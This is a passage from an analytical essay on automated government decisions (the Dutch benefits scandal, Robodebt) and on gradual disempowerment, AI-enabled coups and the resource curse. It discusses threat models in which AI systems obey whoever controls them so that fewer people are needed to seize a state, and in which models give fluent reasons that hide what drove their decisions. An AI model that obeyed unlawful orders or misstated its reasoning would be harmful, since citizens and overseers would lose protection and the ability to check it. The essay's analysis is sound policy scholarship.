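In the Dutch case, the government's wish to automate harmed parents before the technology was ready. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, effectively because the authority had to process so many benefits that it should operate like a machine. Bovens and Zouridis had described this kind of pressure two years earlier and recommended hardship clauses as a remedy. But the authority's computer system was inadequate until 2011. For years, parents faced the rigidity of an automated office, but the authority could not check their claims promptly.

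The Dutch scandal also weakens the common proposal to keep a human in the loop. People did handle the parents' files, but they often assumed that the parents were guilty. They had little incentive to think otherwise, since the tax authority had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. A human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the system, and no incentive to find against the claimant.

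### What governments use AI for now

Much of the language-model use that governments have reported is drafting, summarising and searching, rather than making decisions such as who gets a pension. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reported that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 in 2023. These counts don't measure how much the projects helped.

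In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial from the same period and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Similarly, faster coding at software companies led to few extra releases.

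Mistakes in a draft are usually easy to fix if somebody checks it. But drafting can gradually turn into deciding. If an official asks AI to summarise a 40-page disability claim and reads only the summary, anything the summary leaves out can't affect her decision. Formally she still decides, but she is in much the same position as the Dutch officials who accepted or rejected what the computer proposed.

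Some governments have gone further and let software make the decision, though not usually with language models. In *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* (The New Daily, 2026), the Australian MP Kate Chaney writes that a program now calculates support packages for old people who need care. An assessor enters the information but cannot change the result. Even a reviewing tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the program calculates the package again. Chaney says the government plans something similar for disability support. At the Dutch grants office, by contrast, a student who objected could get a person to reconsider her case.

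Chaney is campaigning for a new law and gives no error rates, so her article is better evidence about who holds the discretion than about how often the program is wrong. She accepts automation for simple payments, such as the refund Australians get after visiting a doctor.

The United States is trying a mix of AI and human review in Medicare, its health insurance for older people. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, which is a real safeguard. But the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, which gives them a reason to refuse, much as the Dutch savings target gave the tax authority a reason to find errors.

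Legal protection has developed slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended considering a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language, publish the algorithms and give people a clear way to seek review. The Australian government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but Chaney wrote in April 2026 that neither the framework nor the audit body existed yet. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and proposed reforms would protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. This seems true of Robodebt, which began as a way to save money.

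### Rules or judgement?

The best argument for automation is that officials are inconsistent. The student whose grant depended on whether the head of department happened to look out of the window had good reason to prefer a computer. Statisticians divide the error in a set of decisions into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose officials set student grants correctly on average, but a typical grant is €50 too high or too low. Their average squared error is 2,500. A program that underpays every student by exactly €30 has an average squared error of 900. The program is more accurate by this measure and treats every student the same. Once somebody finds the mistake, the agency can correct it for all the students together.

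However, applying the same formula to everyone can still produce different errors for different people. Robodebt was accurate for people with steady pay but could be wrong by thousands of dollars for people without it. A program is free of noise only if it accounts for every fact that matters. Speeding fines, which Bovens and Zouridis also studied, are an example. Under the old system, the prosecutor might reduce the fine for a driver who could show that a road sign was missing. The automated system set a fixed fine for each speed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction.

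Automation therefore works best where odd cases are rare or mistakes do little harm. A fixed formula can handle a refund for a doctor's visit because nearly all the relevant facts are on the bill, but it is a poor way to decide whether a family has committed fraud.

There is limited historical support for another argument for discretion, that an official can refuse an unlawful order. Weber said in a 1919 lecture that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but should carry it out conscientiously if his superior insists. The Robodebt royal commissioner wrote of "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers", as quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, but other officials found ways round the warning.

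Still, the warning mattered later. It left documents that investigators could find, and the people involved had to explain them under questioning. A program does not object to its instructions, and it records doubts about them only if somebody has designed it to. An agency that automates its front line also loses the staff who talk to claimants and are likely to notice first that a rule is producing nonsense. The royal commission recommended that managers consult these staff when designing new programmes, which would be hard to do if there were none left. (Staff who can refuse matter even more when a ruler orders something much worse than a false debt.)

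The other argument for discretion is that somebody must answer for the result. Human involvement doesn't guarantee this either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. But it could at least identify who had misled whom, and when. If the same harm had come from a designer's honest misreading of a vague law, there might have been nobody to blame, which is List's responsibility gap. The practical answer is to name an official responsible for each system, as well as one who can overturn its decisions.

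### Can a language model deal with an odd case?

The programs in these examples were rigid because they could use only the facts that had a box. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis suggested that fuzzy logic, a method for handling statements that are partly true, might one day make such programs less rigid. Language models are a much better candidate. If the Australian student wrote that her job had ended in December, a model could read her letter, compare it with her bank statements, and detect that averaging made no sense. It could also apply a vague standard, such as whether a student is "gifted" or "in need", which ordinary software cannot do unless somebody first turns the standard into numbers.

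Reading the letter would not have been enough to save her, though, because the agency had decided to treat an average as evidence, and a model that followed its instructions would have done the same. Similarly, a model that correctly identified why a Dutch mother had underpaid by €200 would have had no hardship clause to apply. Flexible judgement helps only if the law allows it. If a model ignored the rules in sympathetic cases, nobody could hold the agency to them.

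It is also hard to tell whether a model has weighed the facts or only written a letter that sounds as if it had. Models can give fluent reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. Officials do this too, and the one who thought that girls needed less money presumably believed his view was sensible. But the biases of a model that handled every claim in the country would affect far more people, and its polite, individual letters might make those biases harder to notice than the errors in Robodebt's crude demands.

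An agency could test this before using such a model by taking 1,000 old claims and making two altered copies of each, one with a different surname and one with a different date for the end of a job. A model with good judgement should change its decision only when the date matters. If changing the surname alters 3 per cent of decisions, then about 15,000 of 500,000 claimants would get a different decision under a different surname. The agency should also run the unaltered claims several times, because a model may give different answers to the same question. This test is easier to run on software than on officials, who would remember the first version of a claim.

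Passing would show that a model can treat odd cases sensibly, at least when they resemble the old ones. The agency could then follow Danzig's suggestion and extend the model's powers gradually, as it would with a junior official. It could begin cautiously by having ordinary software calculate each benefit and the model check the results, referring any that seem absurd to an official who can change them. A false alarm would waste an hour of the official's time, and a claimant whose case the model missed could still appeal to a person. Australia does not now offer that appeal to the old people whose care its program decides.

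## Would companies and states that no longer need people still serve them?

A claimant who can't get help from an agency's software can still vote, go to court or talk to a newspaper. Governments also have a more selfish reason to treat people well, because they need workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and clerks to run the offices. Companies need staff and customers. If AI did all the work, governments and companies would lose much of this reason.

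In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could then permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. They call this gradual disempowerment. In the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they warn that steady improvement in AI would be dangerous even "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. Each company and ministry would replace people simply because AI did the job better or more cheaply.

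Suppose a government gets most of its money from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. As AI replaces workers, more of its money comes from a few AI companies, so ministers start to listen to those companies first. The companies also pay for much of the news people see, some of it written by AI. Voters hear mostly good things about automation and elect politicians who relax the rules on it, so companies replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think that changes in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce each other in this way until people could no longer reverse them.

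The argument has several premises, and most of them are claims that evidence could support or undermine.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Companies and states serve people partly because they need them | Empirical, about the past and present |
| AI will do nearly all of people's work better or more cheaply | A forecast |
| Ownership, votes and courts will not protect people well enough by themselves | Empirical, with oil-rich states as the nearest test |
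| Losing influence in one system weakens people's influence in the others | Empirical, but nobody has measured how strongly |
| People will not be able to win their influence back | A forecast |
| This would be a catastrophe | Partly a value judgement, since people might stay comfortable |

The first premise is incomplete, because an institution's need for people isn't enough to protect them. Slave-owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly. People must also be able to withhold what the institution needs, by striking, resigning, emigrating or refusing to pay. On the other hand, governments spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working. Pensioners vote, and they have working children who expect to grow old. This is a counterexample to the idea that states look after only the people they need, but it comes from societies where most families still include someone who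 works.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on how strongly the systems affect each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point they lose in the economy costs them *a* points in politics, and each point they lose in politics costs them another *b* points in the economy, perhaps through weaker labour laws. The first loss then causes a further economic loss of 10ab, which causes another of 10(ab)², and so on. If ab is between zero and one, the total economic loss is

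10 / (1 − ab)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, people lose about 13 points in total, so the feedback does little extra damage. With both at 0.9, they lose about 53. If *ab* reaches one, the losses continue until people have no influence left. All these cases are "reinforcing", so showing that the economy and politics affect each other isn't enough to show that people will lose control.

### Companies that trade only with each other

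In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines where this could end for companies, using the example of one that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother who drives her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software, because each change is profitable. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go only into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could grow for centuries, building mines, railways and spaceships, without benefiting anyone.

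Alexander himself objects that a closed loop should form only by accident, because the first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and every investment fund ultimately invests some person's money. Such a loop might consist of one company that buys steel and sells mining robots and another that does the reverse, and the two could go on trading whether or not anyone else wanted either product. In a real accident he mentions, two sellers' pricing programs pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million. That did little harm because the price was only an offer, but two companies that actually bought from each other would be harder to stop.

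Alexander also worries that small errors could add up along a chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred companies served its customer's purpose 99 per cent as well as it should, and the errors multiplied, the whole chain would serve the original purpose only about 37 per cent as well as it should. But customers correct some of these errors. A steel company that delivers the wrong steel loses the order, however many other companies stand between it and the mother with the car.

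He is less worried about non-human owners, such as an automated charity that a rich person sets up to support mathematics. He thinks a charity with 0.1 per cent of all wealth would have about 0.1 per cent of economic power. This is too reassuring, because its share could grow. If the charity reinvested everything and grew by 8 per cent a year, while people spent part of their returns and their wealth grew by 5 per cent, the charity would own half of everything after about 245 years. In a faster-growing economy, it would take much less time. Governments could prevent this by taxing such owners or refusing to recognise them, but they would have to act while people still controlled them.

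Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this, partly because he thinks a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before an economy could form around it. His essay is therefore more useful for showing that growth alone wouldn't mean the economy was serving people than for predicting what will happen.

### Staff who can refuse an order

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how AI could make it easier to seize a state. A leader who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out the orders, and some may refuse, delay or warn the public. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and prepared to storm the Russian parliament. Officers in the special forces balked, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader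 would need the consent of far fewer people.

When an order needs many people, even a small chance that each will object can be a strong safeguard. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing an unlawful plan. If the plan needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only five, that chance is 95 per cent. Real officials do not act independently, since they watch what their colleagues do, and Australia's Robodebt scheme survived for years although many people knew something was wrong with it. Still, automating most of an army or ministry could weaken this safeguard even if the people who remained were just as honest as before.

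AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts. But if a state used copies of one model, they would tend to obey or refuse together. If a leader found a way to make one copy obey, it would probably work on the others too, whereas a leader who persuades one colonel still has to persuade the rest of the army.

### States that live on oil

No state has yet replaced its people with AI, but some have needed little tax money from them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, name the danger from AI after the "resource curse", the theory that wealth from natural resources can leave a country worse off. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the political version of the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with enough oil income can fund itself without taxing its citizens.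 It then depends on them less, and can afford to bribe some opponents and coerce others. Later writers summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

Ross (2015) reviews the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, increase some kinds of corruption, and help to start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979, but after that, those without oil were almost three times as likely to. Many developing countries had by then nationalised their oil industries, which may explain the change, because the profits now went to their rulers instead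 of foreign companies.

The evidence on why this happens is weaker. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, people monitored their officials more in a condition that involved taxation, but not in one that involved a windfall. In surveys from 15 African countries, larger resource revenues were associated with a sense that the state enforced taxes less, and with less demand for democracy. Both results fit the theory about taxes, but they mostly concern how closely citizens watch the government, while Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about whether the government needs its citizens. Ross also describes a rival explanation, that oil money makes holding office more valuable, so rulers try harder to stay in power. That could apply to money from AI even if everyone still paid taxes.

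Some researchers doubt that oil causes authoritarianism. Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might have kept it a monarchy anyway. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) used long historical records to compare each country with its own past. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy. The version published in 2011 argues that earlier studies covered too few years and did not properly account for lasting differences between countries.

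Ross answers that Haber and Menaldo tested whether changes in oil income were followed by changes in government, while the best-supported claim is that a high level of oil income helps dictators to survive. Twenty years of high income can pay for a loyal army, even if one good year may not save a dictator. He and a co-author also found that Haber and Menaldo's result reversed once they allowed oil to have a different effect after 1980. Ross is judging a dispute in which he took part, but one of his other points is quite persuasive. Oil companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make those countries look poorer in oil than they are, and this would make a resource curse look weaker than it is.

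Smith and Waldner think any political curse from oil is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They find no evidence for it once they correct for how the small Gulf states came to be in the data. A tiny monarchy without oil might not have survived as a separate country for researchers to count. Elsewhere, Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and Venezuela's oil arguably helped pay for decades of democracy. Smith and Waldner suggest that in some regions oil may even have helped new democracies last.

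Oil money has probably helped some dictatorships survive, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and weakens poorer ones. Windfalls can do harm even where elections continue. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in central government funding was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption auditors found in local government, and with less educated candidates for mayor.

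Norway is the exception people usually cite. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil in 1969. The state takes most of the profit, saves it in a national fund and limits how much of it governments spend each year. *Curse or Blessing*, from the Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, argues more generally that good institutions determine whether resources help an economy. It credits secure property rights and light regulation for the American shale boom. Norway shows that a good government can handle a windfall. But the state kept taxing its people heavily, and most Norwegian adults work, so its example doesn't show that a government would stay good if it stopped needing its people.

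Qatar is a harder case for the theory. Its citizens pay no tax on their wages and get free health care and often well-paid government jobs, though they have little say in how the country is run. The state needs migrants' labour more, since they do most of the work, yet it treats them much worse and gives them far fewer rights. Rulers may fear unrest among citizens, whom they can't deport, while they can replace a migrant who complains. So a state can keep people comfortable without needing their work, at least if there are few of them, money is plentiful and the rulers still have some reason to care what they think.

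Oil money usually goes to the state, but AI's profits would go first to companies. A government that lived on taxes from three AI companies would still have to please those companies. Ross cites a study of five former Soviet states which found that oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry. That is mildly reassuring about private ownership of AI, unless the companies come to dominate the government. But even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers and police, and AI might remove that need too.

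### Would ownership, votes and courts be enough?

People don't have to work to own a share, cast a vote or win a lawsuit. If AI made companies far more productive, shareholders could become rich and taxes on profits could support everyone else. This is a strong argument that people can lose their jobs without losing all their power. Many retired people live on rent and dividends, although no company needs their labour.

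However, these rights are unequally distributed or depend on other people. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people would get little from higher profits unless governments redistributed them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI may also favour central ownership within companies. A vote matters only if officials respect the result, and a judge needs somebody to enforce a ruling. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic power shapes political decisions, so people who lose their wages may find it harder to defend their other rights. The protections could therefore fail, though these arguments don't prove that they will. Rich democracies have kept elections going through wars and depressions, and people usually fight hard for rights they already have.

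People could also use AI to defend themselves. An AI agent could have read the Australian student's payslips, found the error in her Robodebt demand and drafted an appeal in minutes. If thousands of people had such agents, the agents could have detected that they were all getting the same kind of demand and helped them sue together. This would give more power to people who can't afford lawyers. But the agency would have AI too, probably with much more computing power. A person's agent might also come from a company with its own interest in the dispute. And a good argument would have solved only part of the student's problem, since the agency kept losing to such arguments before tribunals and carried on anyway.

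*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case that people would resist in time. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Technologies spread at different speeds in different countries, people organise against them, and governments change course. In the formula for influence, *a* would then be negative, because people who lost economic power would gain political power by organising. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, the original loss of 10 points would shrink to 8.

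People may react before AI can do what they fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". The most serious disruptions, in his view, may come from people's reactions as well as from the technology itself. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

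This criticism seems right about what the gradual scenarios leave out, but it is less clearly a reason for optimism. Resistance can fail, and a struggle between countries could push them to automate their armies faster. The history of weapons, Jedlička's main example, is mixed evidence. Governments learned how to build bombs that could destroy cities and built them within a few years, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Workers would also have to win legal or political protection before AI could replace them, because a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers.

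Slow adoption would give them more time to do this, and AI has so far had much smaller effects on whole companies than on single tasks. But institutions can also be slow to change. The Dutch rule on repaying childcare allowances lasted six years after officials warned that it was too harsh. Slow adoption helps only if reform is faster, and a country could easily pass the point at which it needed new laws without noticing.

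### Safeguards and their weaknesses

One response, favoured by Drago and Laine, is to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive rather than AI that replaces them, so that companies and states still need them. This would preserve people's bargaining power without relying on anyone's goodwill, but it works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. In chess, strong players with computers could beat computers alone for some years, until the programs improved so much that human advice was more likely to make their moves worse than better. If the same happened in banking, a bank that kept its loan officers would be paying them on principle, and rival banks might choose not to keep theirs.

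Governments could instead require that judges, military commanders and the officials who authorise force be human, so that somebody could refuse an unlawful order. But a leader can fill a few posts with loyal people far more easily than a whole army, and an official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may stop reading them. There would need to be many such posts, and several independent bodies would have to fill them. That would slow the state down, which a government might not accept if a hostile neighbour had automated its own forces.

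Broad ownership of AI companies would give people an income that didn't depend on work. Alexander hopes that governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and he thinks the result would be really good, at least for a while. But people can sell their shares. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. Alaska avoids this problem by paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, without giving them shares they could sell. But in 2016, when oil revenue was down, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The security of a dividend therefore depends on the recipients' power to defend it, and small shareholders rarely have much power over a company.

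Another proposal is to build AI systems that obey the law even when their owner or a head of government orders them to break it. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and clerks provide now, and every copy of the system would provide it. Alexander doubts that such rules would constrain a very intelligent company that wanted to make money. He points out that companies already look for loopholes, and argues that a superintelligent company would probably always find one. His objection is strongest for an AI that wants something the law forbids and weaker for one that cares about the law's purpose, though nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about that reliably.

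Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would have trouble when the people in power changed it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had arrested many opposition deputies or driven them into hiding, and armed Nazis filled the building during the vote. An AI civil servant would have had to either accept the act and serve the dictatorship, or decide for itself that the vote was invalid. Few people would want to give software the power to make that decision about every law a parliament passes.
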